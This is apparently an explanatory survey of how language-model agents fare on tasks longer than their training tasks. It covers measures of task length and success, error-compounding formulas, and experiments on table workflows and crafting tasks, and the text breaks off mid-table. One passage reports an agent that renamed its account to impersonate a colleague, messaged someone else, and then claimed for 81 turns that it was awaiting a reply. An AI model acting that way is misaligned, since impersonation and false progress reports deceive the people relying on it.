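# How language-model agents perform on tasks longer than those they were trained on

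## What task length means and what counts as going beyond training

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching a website, editing a file or running a command, and using each result to choose the next action. Training on long tasks is slow and expensive, so an agent may learn on tasks with a few steps and then face tasks with many. Agents tend to do worse on the longer ones. It is hard to explain why, partly because researchers use "longer" for several different quantities, and partly because similar-looking experiments test different things.

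### The agent loop and two ways to train for it

Anthropic's developer guide *Agent loop* and OpenAI's *Running agents* describe essentially the same basic cycle. The model reads the task and whatever has happened so far, then responds with a tool call, a request to a piece of software. The surrounding program executes the call and passes the result back, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this cycle for web-browsing agents. A policy maps the observations and actions so far to the next action, and the run ends when the agent issues a stop signal or reaches a step limit.

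*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks when the program surrounding it, which the survey calls the harness, is better. Any task length at which a model fails therefore applies to that model and harness together.

Models learn to act in this loop mainly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model the correct action for a given situation and adjust its weights to make that action more likely. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, trained models of 1.7 to 27 billion parameters this way on chains of table operations such as sorting and filtering. Each training example paired the current state of the tables with the correct next call. Those states all resulted from correct actions, whereas an agent doing a task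 has to continue from the results of its own actions, including any mistakes.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, a checker scores the attempts, and the training procedure raises the probability of the actions that led to high scores. Shen and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. A single score at the end of a long run gives little information about which of the many actions led to it. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, found that greater length alone made training unstable. They attributed this to the difficulty of assigning credit to individual actions and of reaching any success by chance. Developers often combine reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. *KLong* (2026) trained an agent with supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

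### Measures of length

The required length of a task is the fewest steps needed to complete it, where a step is one action or one update of the task's state. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site. This requires eight actions, from the search to the checkout, and the required length is still eight if an agent takes thirty. Researchers determine required length from expert demonstrations, a solver or the task's specification. These methods are not quite equivalent, since an expert's solution may include an unnecessary step.

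Realized length is the number of steps an agent took. If a task requires twenty operations and the agent fails three times at each before succeeding, the log shows eighty actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two figures to argue that observed length often reflects error. Finding more failures among longer logs therefore proves very little about whether length causes failure, because the failures may have made the logs long. The paper also gives a real example, in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

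Training can change realized length even when the task stays the same. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), a model from the study's shorter "8K" training setting solved one command-line task in five of eight attempts, averaging 13.0 rounds of the loop per run. A model from the "16K" setting solved it in three of eight and averaged 23.1 rounds. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) reports a similar contrast on Sudoku puzzles that need at least 15 moves. Under one reinforcement-learning method, the agent took more excess turns as training went on, while under the other it stayed close to the minimum.

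*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that direct simulated robots, classifies missions by the number of successful robot skills in an expert's solution, from 10 to 90. It always takes this count from the version of the mission in which nothing goes wrong, so that dropped objects and changed orders can add to the realized length without changing the mission's class.

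The definition of a turn varies between companies. In Anthropic's documentation, a turn is one pass through the agent loop. In OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a turn runs from the user's message to the agent's final reply and can contain many model calls and tool calls, so forty turns by Anthropic's definition may be one by OpenAI's. Here a turn means one exchange between the model and its environment or user. A turn in this sense can still contain several steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of steps per turn, and in its experiments task length is the number of turns multiplied by the steps in each.

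Length can also be measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) uses tokens for both its training length and its test length, which suits a model that reasons at length before it answers. For agents, the number of tokens can be a poor measure of the number of steps. When Nie and colleagues added irrelevant tables to the prompts of an eight-step task, the average prompt grew from 542 to 2,390 tokens, but the task still required eight steps.

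Chen and colleagues distinguish between long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory. A long task requires many steps. A long context means that the model can attend to many tokens at once, which depends on both the model and the system that serves it. Long-term memory means that information from one step or session remains available in a later one, which depends on the whole system. Any of these can occur without the others. Shen and colleagues let their web agent take up to thirty steps but show it only the three most recent pages and a list of its past actions, so a long run fits in a modest context. A shopping assistant that stores a customer's shoe size between unrelated two-step errands has long-term memory but performs no long task.

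Task length can also be measured in time. Clock time depends on the speed of the tools and the model. The time a human would need measures how demanding the task is, and the evaluation organisation METR uses it to compare agents on very different work.

### Measures of success, on a five-line ledger

An invented task illustrates the measures of success. An agent keeps a stock ledger that opens at 10 crates. Five changes arrive, one per turn, and the agent writes the new total after each, so the required length is five.

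| Line | Change | True total | Agent's total, free run | Agent's total, correct-prefix test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add 4 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | remove 3 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | add 6 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | remove 2 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| 5 | add 5 | 20 | 18 | 20 |

In a free run, the agent continues from the results of its own earlier actions. It makes a mistake on line 3 and writes 16. On line 4 it subtracts 2 from 16 and writes 14. That total is wrong, but line 4 counts as correct because step accuracy, as Sinha and colleagues define it, judges each step from the state before it. Line 5 counts as wrong because the agent should have added 5 to 14 and written 19. Step accuracy in the free run is therefore three out of five.

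In the correct-prefix test, the tester restores the true total before every line and asks for only the next entry. The agent now starts line 4 from 17 and line 5 from 15, gets both right, and scores four out of five. The difference comes from line 5. With only one ledger, we can't tell whether the difference is due to bad luck or whether the wrong entry higher up the page made another error more likely, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

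Task success is the share of whole tasks completed, so it depends on what counts as completed. This free run failed by any rule, since it ended on 18. If the agent had corrected its slip on line 3 and finished on 20 after six entries, the run would still fail under the rule used by Sinha and colleagues, who count a task as a success only if the model makes no mistake along the way. Nie and colleagues check the final result and how the agent reached it, but let the agent retry rejected calls as long as the total stays within twice the required length. Under a rule like theirs, the corrected run would pass, since it used six of the ten permitted entries.

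The choice of rule can reverse a result. Nie and colleagues gave twenty sixteen-step tasks to a 27-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on their workflows. In the correct-prefix test, it departed from the expected action at least once in every task. In free runs it completed sixteen of the twenty, because the environment rejected wrong calls without damaging the tables and the model tried again. A 1.7-billion-parameter model, also untrained on these workflows, showed the opposite pattern. On four-step tasks, it chose the expected action in 42.5% of correct-prefix tests but completed only two of twenty tasks.

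The last measure, the 50% length, is the task length at which the success rate falls to one half, so it requires ledgers of several lengths. Suppose the agent gets twenty ledgers at each length and finishes 18 of the five-line ledgers, 14 of the ten-line ones, 10 of the fifteen-line ones and 5 of the twenty-line ones. Its 50% length is fifteen lines. METR's "time horizon" is a 50% length expressed in the minutes a human would need, estimated from a curve fitted to many unrelated tasks.

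### Three experiments that resemble each other

Length extrapolation is success on tasks whose required length exceeds anything in training. Measuring it requires knowing the training length and testing above it, preferably with nothing else changed. Kim and colleagues built tasks for this purpose in which the decision rules stay the same and only the number of required actions grows. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.7-billion-parameter model on four-step workflows. It completed 20 of 20 tasks at four steps, 5 of 20 at eight and none at sixteen. Another copy, fine-tuned on sixteen-step workflows, completed 17 of 20 at that length. The second copy's score isn't evidence of extrapolation, because it was trained at the length tested, but it shows that a model of this size can learn sixteen-step workflows, so size alone doesn't explain the first copy's failure at that length.

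*Reasoning Cache* gives two reasons to expect models to struggle past the training length. A model rewarded only when it finishes within a fixed budget learns to finish early, and will tend to stop too soon when the budget grows. If it does continue, it has to generate text from histories longer than any it saw in training. Its performance then depends on whether it has learned an operation it can chain indefinitely or a method that worked only at the training length.

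Even here, "training length" is ambiguous. The model that Nie and colleagues fine-tuned had already been trained on general text of unknown variety, so the four steps describe only the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model completed none of the eight-step or sixteen-step tasks, so it had little hidden skill to draw on. The ambiguity is greater in *KLong*. A full task can take more than twelve hours, so the developers cut runs off at a time limit, raised the limit in stages, and split each run into overlapping pieces that fit the model's context. The training length could be the length of the full task, the truncated run or the piece, and a claim of extrapolation would mean something different in each case.

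A test can also go beyond training in ways other than length. Bernat and colleagues exclude one family of missions, on packaging, from their training set. An agent may therefore fail a long packaging mission because it wasn't trained on packaging missions, rather than because of the mission's length.

Many studies take a ready-made model and lengthen the task. For their HORIZON benchmark, Wang and colleagues either insert necessary sub-tasks into an existing task, such as extra permission checks in an operating system, or join several independent tasks into one. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running sum, much like the ledger above. Even the best of the open models in their main comparison fell below 50% task success within 15 turns, although it was almost perfect on the first. But outsiders don't know how long the model's training tasks were, so they can't tell from this decline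 whether 15 turns is well within its training length or far beyond it.

Such a sweep can show how a given model's success falls with length, whether its step accuracy holds steady, and which of two models lasts longer. It can also isolate causes if the experimenter edits the history and observes the next step. Its weakness is that longer tasks usually differ in more than length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran the same problem at two lengths on two open models and scored only the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, average accuracy on these steps was lower when the prompt asked for twice as many steps. The longer version also needed longer lists in the prompt, which seem to account for the largest part of the drop.

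Other experimenters keep the task the same and raise the limit on steps. Shen and colleagues allowed up to 30 steps on website tasks, most of which need about six, and prompted the agent to check again whenever it declared itself finished. Success rose from 23% to at least 28%. This is evidence that the agent could use extra actions, by looking at another page or reversing a hasty decision. It isn't evidence about longer tasks, because the tasks required no more steps than before, even though a run may well grow longer than any in training and leave the agent working from an unfamiliar length of history.

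The step limit matters in the other designs too, because a tight limit can make an agent look unable to handle long tasks. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model completed 16 of 20 sixteen-step tasks. It averaged 22.8 calls and had at least one call rejected in every run, so it would have completed none of the tasks with a limit of sixteen calls.

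## What a constant error rate per step would predict

The simplest explanation for agents doing worse on longer tasks is that each step carries some risk of error, and longer tasks have more steps. An agent could be as accurate at step 100 as at step 1 and still fail most 100-step tasks. Calculating how fast success would fall from this effect alone is easy and gives a baseline for judging measured declines.

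### The compounding formula

Take a task with a required length of H steps. The calculation rests on two assumptions. First, the agent has the same chance p of getting each step right, regardless of how the other steps went. Second, it never recovers from an error, so one wrong step fails the task. Task success is then the chance of H correct steps in a row:

P(success) = p × p × … × p = p^H

To find the length at which success falls to some level s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore:

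H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With a step accuracy of 99%, the 50% length is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. With 99.9%, it is about 693.

| Step accuracy | Success at 10 steps | Success at 100 steps | 80% length | 50% length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | 2 steps | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 223 steps | 693 steps |

When p is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks ten times as long. The 80% length is about a third of the 50% length, whatever the value of p, so comparing the two lengths is a quick way to check whether real data fit a constant error rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) derives the same ratio for tasks measured by how long they take humans.

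### One formula, two opposite conclusions

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this formula to argue that language models which write one token after another are "doomed". The slides of his MIT talk, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), define e as the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He says the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign. He repeated the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

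If e were 1%, an answer would have a 50% chance of being correct at 69 tokens, or around fifty words. Models regularly write much longer correct answers, so either e is far below 1% or the assumptions are wrong. LeCun defines an error as a token that takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, after which no continuation can make it correct. The assumption of no recovery is therefore true by definition, and a slip that the model later corrects doesn't count towards e. The argument then depends on how large e is and whether it stays constant. Any constant e above zero eventually pushes the chance of success towards zero, but at one error per million tokens, that chance would still be 50% at about 693,000 tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats constancy, independence and the lack of recovery as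 hypotheses to test on real systems.

Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They find that the 50% length grows with step accuracy p at a rate of ln(2) / (p × ln(p)²), or approximately 0.69 / (1 − p)² when p is near 1. Raising step accuracy by 0.1 percentage points therefore adds 0.07 steps to the 50% length when accuracy is 90%, but nearly eight when it is 99%.

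Each doubling of the 50% length therefore takes a smaller improvement in per-step accuracy, from 99% to about 99.5% and then to about 99.75%. A benchmark of single steps would show progress slowing down while the feasible task length kept doubling. This is a useful correction to LeCun's pessimism, but it requires the error rate to keep halving, which the formula doesn't guarantee. It also depends on both assumptions, and Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell during their running-sum task.

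### Error rates that rise or vary

Suppose the error rate starts at 1% on the first step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. The probability of success is then the product of 0.99, 0.989, 0.988 and so on. It drops below one half at step 29, where the error rate is only 3.8%, instead of at step 69 as with a constant 1% rate. By step 69, it is about 4%. At ten steps, it is 86% with the rising rate and 90% with the constant one, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in a few dozen runs.

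Variation between tasks makes the success rate fall more slowly at longer lengths than a single constant error rate would predict. Suppose an agent has a step accuracy of 99.9% on half of the tasks and 95% on the other half, and that neither figure changes during a task. At 50 steps, it completes 95% of the easier tasks and 8% of the harder ones, for an average of 51%. At 200 steps, it completes 82% of the easier tasks and practically none of the harder ones, for an average of 41%. A single constant error rate that gave 51% at 50 steps would give only 7% at 200.

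The curve flattens because runs on the harder tasks fail earlier. On the first step, the average error rate across all tasks is 2.55%. The runs still correct after 50 steps are mostly on easier tasks, and their average error rate on the next step is below 0.5%. The average falls even though the agent doesn't get better at any task as it goes along.

Steps can also differ within a task. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a small number of "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, carry most of the risk in a long text. They replace the single error rate with two:

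P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of key tokens among n, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower error rate of the rest. The same reasoning applies to an agent's steps. If a 100-step task has ten difficult decisions, each with a 5% error rate, and the other ninety steps never fail, the success rate is 0.95^10, or 60%. For a 400-step task, the success rate would be 13% with forty such decisions, 36% with twenty, and still 60% with only ten.

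The shape of the decline therefore depends on how k grows. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that k grows more slowly than n or stops growing, but their evidence is thin. They cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If that share is the same at every length, k grows in proportion to n, and the decline is slower but still exponential. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

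### Errors that the agent can undo

Recovery can change the predictions even more. Suppose a task has 16 steps, each call has a 70% chance of being right, and the environment rejects wrong calls without doing any damage. If the agent had to make 16 correct calls in a row, it would succeed 0.3% of the time. If it may make up to 32 calls, the limit that Nie and colleagues would set for a task of this length, it succeeds more than 99% of the time. The second figure assumes that each attempt has an independent 70% chance of being right, whereas an agent that keeps making the same wrong call gains nothing from the extra attempts.

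Many errors persist until the agent notices and repairs them. Miranda proposes modelling this as a chain with two states, on track and off track. Let e be the chance per step of going off track and r the chance per step of getting back. An agent that starts on track is on track after n steps with probability:

r / (e + r) + [e / (e + r)] × (1 − e − r)^n

With an error rate e of 1% per step and a recovery rate r of 5% per step, the agent is on track 84% of the time after 69 steps and 83% of the time after 693. Without recovery, the figures would be 50% and 0.1%. Even a modest ability to repair errors makes the success rate level off well above zero.

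Some errors are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step immediately repairs nine errors out of ten and can never repair the tenth, its effective error rate is 0.1%. Its success rate still falls towards zero as tasks get longer, but it reaches 50% at 693 steps instead of 69. For long tasks, the rate of permanent errors may matter much more than the overall error rate.

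Sinha and colleagues count a task as failed if the agent makes any mistake. Under that rule, recovering from an error can't raise task success, and self-conditioning can't lower it, because self-conditioning begins only after an error. Self-conditioning can still reduce step accuracy. Under a rule that lets the agent correct itself, recovery can raise task success and self-conditioning can reduce it.

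### Skill that matters only in longer chains

All the calculations so far treat a long task as a collection of short ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argue in *h1* that long tasks also require skills that single steps don't exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate results. They test this by chaining school-level maths problems, so that the answer to one problem becomes a number in the next. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings are used to set the price of a wallet, and the money still needed to buy the wallet becomes the number of pages in a letter. The model sees the whole chain at once and has to give the final answer.

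A three-billion-parameter model solved 82.79% of single problems. If it were equally accurate on each problem in a chain, it would solve 68.54% of two-problem chains and 56.75% of three-problem chains, but it solved 35.06% and 20.07%. A mixture of easy and hard chains can't explain this shortfall, because such a mixture would raise success on long chains above what the average step accuracy predicts.

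Motwani and colleagues represent the gap with a second factor. If s_j is the probability that the reasoning is still correct after step j, then:

s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1), with s_0 = 1

Here p is the reliability of a single step and σ_j is the reliability of whatever else is needed at depth j. If every σ_j is 1, the formula reduces to p^H, where H is the number of steps. If σ_j is below 1, the success rate can fall sharply even when the agent is nearly perfect on single steps, and raising p alone won't prevent this.

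The reported accuracies imply a σ of about 0.51 at the second step, 0.69 at the third, 0.40 at the fourth and 0.64 at the fifth. These values are all well below 1, but they don't fall steadily with depth. Because σ is whatever remains after dividing out p, the low values could reflect a missing skill, the longer prompt or the unusual numbers that chaining produces. In training, practice on chains helped more than practice on single problems, which gives some support to the missing-skill explanation. The comparison with p^H alone shows only that single-step accuracy predicted success on these chains poorly.

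### When short tasks are enough

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ask the opposite question: when does mastery of short tasks guarantee success on long ones? They study agents that try to reach a goal state, such as a location in a maze. The agent's policy π chooses an action a from the current state s and the goal g. A planner can suggest a waypoint w on the way to g. The policy is invariant to planning if it acts in the same way towards the goal as towards the waypoint:

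π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

For example, a driver going from London to Edinburgh via York should take the same first road as a driver going only to York.

The proof repeatedly doubles the distance over which the agent can reach goals. Suppose that the agent acts optimally towards every goal within distance c, wherever it starts. For a goal up to 2c away, a halfway waypoint is within distance c, so the agent takes the best action towards the waypoint. Because it is invariant to planning, it takes the same action when given the distant goal. This reasoning applies again after each move, so the agent can reach any goal within 2c. Repeating the argument extends the range to 4c, then 8c.

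The conditions are demanding because the agent has to act optimally for all nearby goals from all starting states, and the longer tasks can't involve states outside that set. The waypoint also has to lie on a shortest path, according to a distance measure under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Invariance alone isn't enough. A policy that acts at random is perfectly invariant because it ignores the goal, but it often misses even nearby goals. When Myers and colleagues trained simulated four-legged robots on goals up to 10 metres away, none of the methods they tested extended perfectly to greater distances.

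Another assumption for imperfect agents is that success falls by a constant factor η each time the distance doubles. This decline is much gentler than p^H, which squares the success rate with each doubling. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time at some length, p^H predicts 81% at twice the length, 43% at eight times and 19% at sixteen times. An η of 0.9 gives 81%, 66% and 59%. On a simple navigation task, the best method had an η of about 0.8, while several others were near 0.5.

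Myers and colleagues leave language-based agents to future work, and there are good reasons to doubt that they meet the condition. On the stock ledger, an agent that considered only the last total and the next change would be invariant, because line 5 would be the same problem in a ledger of any length. But a language model also reads the task description and the history, and both can change with length. In one of Zhao's paired-length experiments, a model in effect acted differently towards a distant goal than towards a waypoint on the way, and the difference was large. Its failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

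### What a success curve alone can't distinguish

Most studies report the share of tasks completed at each length, but several of the mechanisms above can produce the same curve. The mixture of easier and harder tasks gave 51% success at 50 steps and 41% at 200. If tasks are all alike, and at each step an agent has a 2% chance of going off track and a 1.4% chance of getting back, the success rates are 52% and 41%. A few hundred runs at each length would not be enough to distinguish the two.

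Zhao proves a more general version of this result. The same curve can come from error rates that fall, stay constant or rise during each task, given a suitable spread of difficulty between tasks. Even a curve that matches p^H exactly could come from a rising error rate, if variation between tasks cancelled out its effect. For the same reason, a flattening curve doesn't establish that agents become more reliable as they go, although Ord later interpreted the human-time data that way.

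Running each task twice helps distinguish a mixture of easier and harder tasks from tasks that are all alike. In the mixture, most of the successes at 50 steps come from the easier tasks, so both runs succeed on 46% of tasks. If the tasks are all alike and the runs are independent, both succeed on only 27%. A log of each step would also show whether the agent had made errors and repaired them.

To tell whether errors become more likely later in a task or longer tasks are harder from the start, a tester has to check the longer runs partway through. Repeating the runs isn't enough, because both patterns can produce the same completion rates. The earlier agent, whose error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a step, completes 86% of ten-step tasks and 49% of 29-step tasks. So does an agent whose error rate is constant within each task but higher in longer ones, at 1.45% per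 step in ten-step tasks and 2.4% in 29-step tasks. After ten steps of a 29-step task, however, the first agent is still correct in 86% of runs and the second in 78%.

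## Learning from short examples, tested on long tasks

Nie and colleagues ran this kind of check on a model they had fine-tuned on four-step workflows. They gave it workflows of eight and sixteen steps, and also tested each step separately after correcting all the earlier ones. The model still did badly on the later steps, so accumulated errors can't be the only reason for its decline. Much of the study is about what else went wrong.

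### The workflow experiment

A workflow in this study is a chain of 4, 8 or 16 operations on small tables. Each operation recalculates a column, sorts or filters the rows, or selects columns, and the next operation starts from the result. Software tools do the calculations, so the model only has to choose the next operation and write the call. At each step the prompt shows every table made so far, the number of calls left and two "recipes", each of which lists a tool, its settings, the table it reads and the table it creates. One recipe is the correct next operation and the other comes from elsewhere in the same workflow. The model can tell them apart because the correct recipe reads a table that already exists and creates one that doesn't exist yet.

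The prompt contains the current tables and the latest error message, if any, but no transcript of earlier turns. Since rejected calls leave the tables unchanged and the call limit is twice the required length, an early mistake uses up a call but does very little other harm.

The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Nie and colleagues trained separate copies on workflows of each length. They trained each copy on 800 examples of a correct next action, then tested it on twenty new workflows.

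| Training | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these workflows | 2/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Four-step workflows | 20/20 | 5/20 | 0/20 |
| Workflows of the tested length | 20/20 | 20/20 | 17/20 |

The hard part for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was choosing between the recipes, not writing the call. When Nie and colleagues supplied the right recipe, it wrote 167 of 168 calls correctly.

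### Falling accuracy without earlier errors

The copy trained on four-step workflows (the "four-step model") chose the right action every time on workflows of that length, but in the correct-prefix test its accuracy after step four was 68.8% on eight-step workflows and 50.4% on sixteen-step ones. Guessing at random between the two recipes would give 50%.

In a second experiment, Nie and colleagues used twenty new sixteen-step workflows, along with the first four and first eight steps of each as shorter tasks. In the correct-prefix test on the full workflows, the four-step model's accuracy fell with each block of four steps. It got 79 of 80 actions right in steps 1 to 4, then 60, 49 and 42 of 80 in the next three blocks.

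The agent got 139 of 160 right on the first eight steps, whether the workflow ended at step 8 or continued to step 16. Its accuracy depended on how far the workflow had progressed, not on the task's total length. In Zhao's paired-length experiments, asking for more steps lowered accuracy on the early ones, but the longer prompts also contained longer lists. In this test, the early prompts differed little except in the number of calls left.

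The table below uses these figures to separate the effects of accumulating errors from those of falling step accuracy. The second column assumes that accuracy stays at the 98.75% measured in the first four steps. The third multiplies the accuracies measured in each block. Both ignore retries.

| Required length | Predicted with constant accuracy | Predicted with measured accuracy | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
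| 4 | 95% | 95% | 19/20 |
| 8 | 90% | 30% | 8/20 |
| 16 | 82% | 0.3% | 0/20 |

If the error rate per step had stayed constant, accumulated errors would have lowered success from 95% to 82%. The fall in step accuracy accounts for nearly all of the decline.

The model completed none of the sixteen-step workflows, even though it had 32 calls for each and could retry rejected steps. If it got the first four steps right and then had an independent 50% chance of being right on each call, it would complete more than 80% of them. It probably kept making the same wrong choices, because it always wrote its most probable answer and a rejection changed the prompt only by adding an error message and lowering the number of calls left.

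### Changing what the model sees

Each completed step in a workflow adds a finished table to the prompt. The four-step model was trained on prompts with at most three of these tables, so from step five onwards its prompts were unlike any in its training. Nie and colleagues varied the display to find out which feature of these longer prompts caused the problem.

The amount of text seems to matter little. Adding eight large irrelevant tables to eight-step workflows more than quadrupled the average prompt length, but correct actions fell only from 138 to 136 out of 160, and completed workflows from eight to seven out of twenty. With some smaller additions, only four were completed. But this test leaves out an important feature of real progress. No recipe reads the irrelevant tables, whereas the tables that accumulate in a longer workflow are the inputs and outputs of real recipes, and the model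 has to work out which of them matters now.

The "compact" view had a much larger effect. It shows the contents of only the table that the correct recipe reads and marks the others as "available". In this view, the four-step model, which was trained on workflows of no more than four steps, completed 20 of 20 eight-step workflows and 18 of 20 sixteen-step ones. Its correct-prefix accuracy after step four rose to 100% and 98.3%, respectively. On twenty new sixteen-step workflows, it again completed 18 in compact view and none in full view.

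Unfortunately, the compact view also makes the correct answer easier to guess. Suppose an old table s0 and a newer one a1 both exist, and the correct recipe turns a1 into a2. The compact view shows the contents of a1 and hides those of s0. If the wrong recipe reads s0, the hidden contents are a clue that it is wrong.

To find out how much this clue matters, Nie and colleagues added the same hint to both views, naming the table to read. They also tried a view that shows the two most recently created tables, regardless of which recipe is correct. All five conditions below use the four-step model on the same twenty workflows, each sixteen steps long.

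| Display | Correct-prefix accuracy | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 66.6% | 0/20 |
| Two most recent tables | 78.4% | 0/20 |
| Full, with hint | 88.1% | 7/20 |
| Compact | 98.1% | 17/20 |
| Compact, with hint | 99.4% | 19/20 |

The hint alone produced about two-thirds of the compact view's gain in accuracy, so pointing to the right table probably explains much of that view's benefit. It doesn't seem to explain all of it, because with the same hint the model completed 19 workflows in compact view and only 7 in full view. But the model had never seen such a hint in training and may not have used it fully. Hiding tables also shortens the prompt and makes the remaining table more prominent, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

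The view with the two most recent tables gave better results on the workflows that Nie and colleagues had cut to three lengths. The four-step model got 78, 73, 73 and 70 of 80 actions right in successive blocks. Multiplying these accuracies over every step predicts success rates of 90%, 63% and 25% at 4, 8 and 16 steps, and the model completed 19, 13 and 4 of 20 workflows at those lengths. After an initial drop, its step accuracy stayed nearly steady at around 90%, so most of the decline in success came from errors accumulating over more steps. In full view, the same model's success on the same workflows declined mainly because its step accuracy fell. The way a program displays a task can therefore change the balance between these two causes.

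### The same failure without a change in length

Nie and colleagues then trained models on sixteen-step workflows in one view and tested them on sixteen-step workflows in both views. They ran the training three times with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and once with an 8-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the number of workflows completed out of fifty.

| Training view and test view | 1.7B, first run | 1.7B, second run | 1.7B, third run | 8B |
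|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, then full | 45 | 49 | 35 | 50 |
| Full, then compact | 24 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Compact, then full | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compact, then compact | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

The models trained in compact view had practised all sixteen steps and could do them almost perfectly. In full view, they failed as completely as the four-step model had, and the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right action in only 42% of correct-prefix tests. An unfamiliar display can therefore reduce success on long tasks to zero, even when the tasks are no longer than those in training. The four-step model may have failed for a similar reason, since the later steps of a long workflow come with a display it hadn't seen, but the crossover doesn't prove this.

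Training in compact view may teach a model only to follow the clue, but two further tests make this less likely to be the full explanation. In the first, models learned from a view that shows the two most recent tables, whatever the correct answer is. In three runs, they completed 38, 44 and 43 of 50 workflows in that view, but only 2 of 50 each time in full view. However, the newest table in a simple chain is usually the right one to read, so these models could have learned to rely on recency.

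The second test removed that possibility. Both recipes read the same table and would run, but the right choice depended on whether the table contained a negative number. Nie and colleagues built pairs of workflows in which changing one number reversed the correct choice. Models trained in compact view got both workflows right in all 50 pairs in that view, but in only 9 pairs in full view. Models trained in full view learned almost nothing and stayed close to chance even in full view, so this test doesn't show that training in full view works better.

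Mixing the views in training didn't solve the problem either. In a pilot, a model trained half in full view and half in compact view completed one of ten workflows in full view, while a model trained only in full view completed eight.

### What the workflow study leaves open

Nie and colleagues held the number of training actions at 800 for each length, so the four-step model learned from 200 workflows, the eight-step copy from 100 and the sixteen-step copy from 50. The four-step model's failure can't be due to too few workflows, because it trained on the most. Training on longer workflows added later steps, but it also meant longer prompts and less variety, and any of these could have contributed to the sixteen-step copy's three failures.

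The evidence on longer workflows also comes from a single trained model, one of five that reached perfect success on four-step workflows. Zero successes in twenty workflows is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to larger models. Nie and colleagues trained the 8-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models at each length, and both completed all twenty workflows at every length they had trained on, but neither was tested on workflows longer than those in its training. The 27-billion-parameter model could already complete most sixteen-step workflows before any training on them, so there is good reason to doubt that training on four-step workflows would leave it unable to complete any of them. The study also includes simulated science experiments, but the longer tasks in those experiments were also different kinds of task.

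### A model trained from scratch on short tasks

Qwen3-1.7B was pretrained on a large amount of text before it was given table workflows, so some of its ability may have come from pretraining. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by training a model of about 100 million parameters from scratch on invented crafting tasks.

The agent receives some ingredients, mixed with items it doesn't need, and has 20 turns to make a target item, combining items once per turn. The recipes aren't in the prompt, so the model must have learned them in training. Before acting, it reasons backwards from the target. For example, to make a Star Elixir it needs a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix, to make a Ruby Matrix it needs Nymph Gel and Quartz Solution, and so on until it reaches something it can make from the inventory.

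Men and colleagues classify tasks as short (one to five steps), middle-length (six to eight), or long (nine or more). They trained models on different mixtures of these tasks for the same number of updates, then tested each model eight times on each of 480 tasks per group. The table gives the average success rate.

| Training data | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short tasks | 89.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
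| All short, 5% of middle | 92.5% | 45.1% | 0.8% |
| All short, 50% of middle | 91.3% | 48.7% | 0.8% |
| All short and middle | 98.0% | 87.7% | 1.7% |
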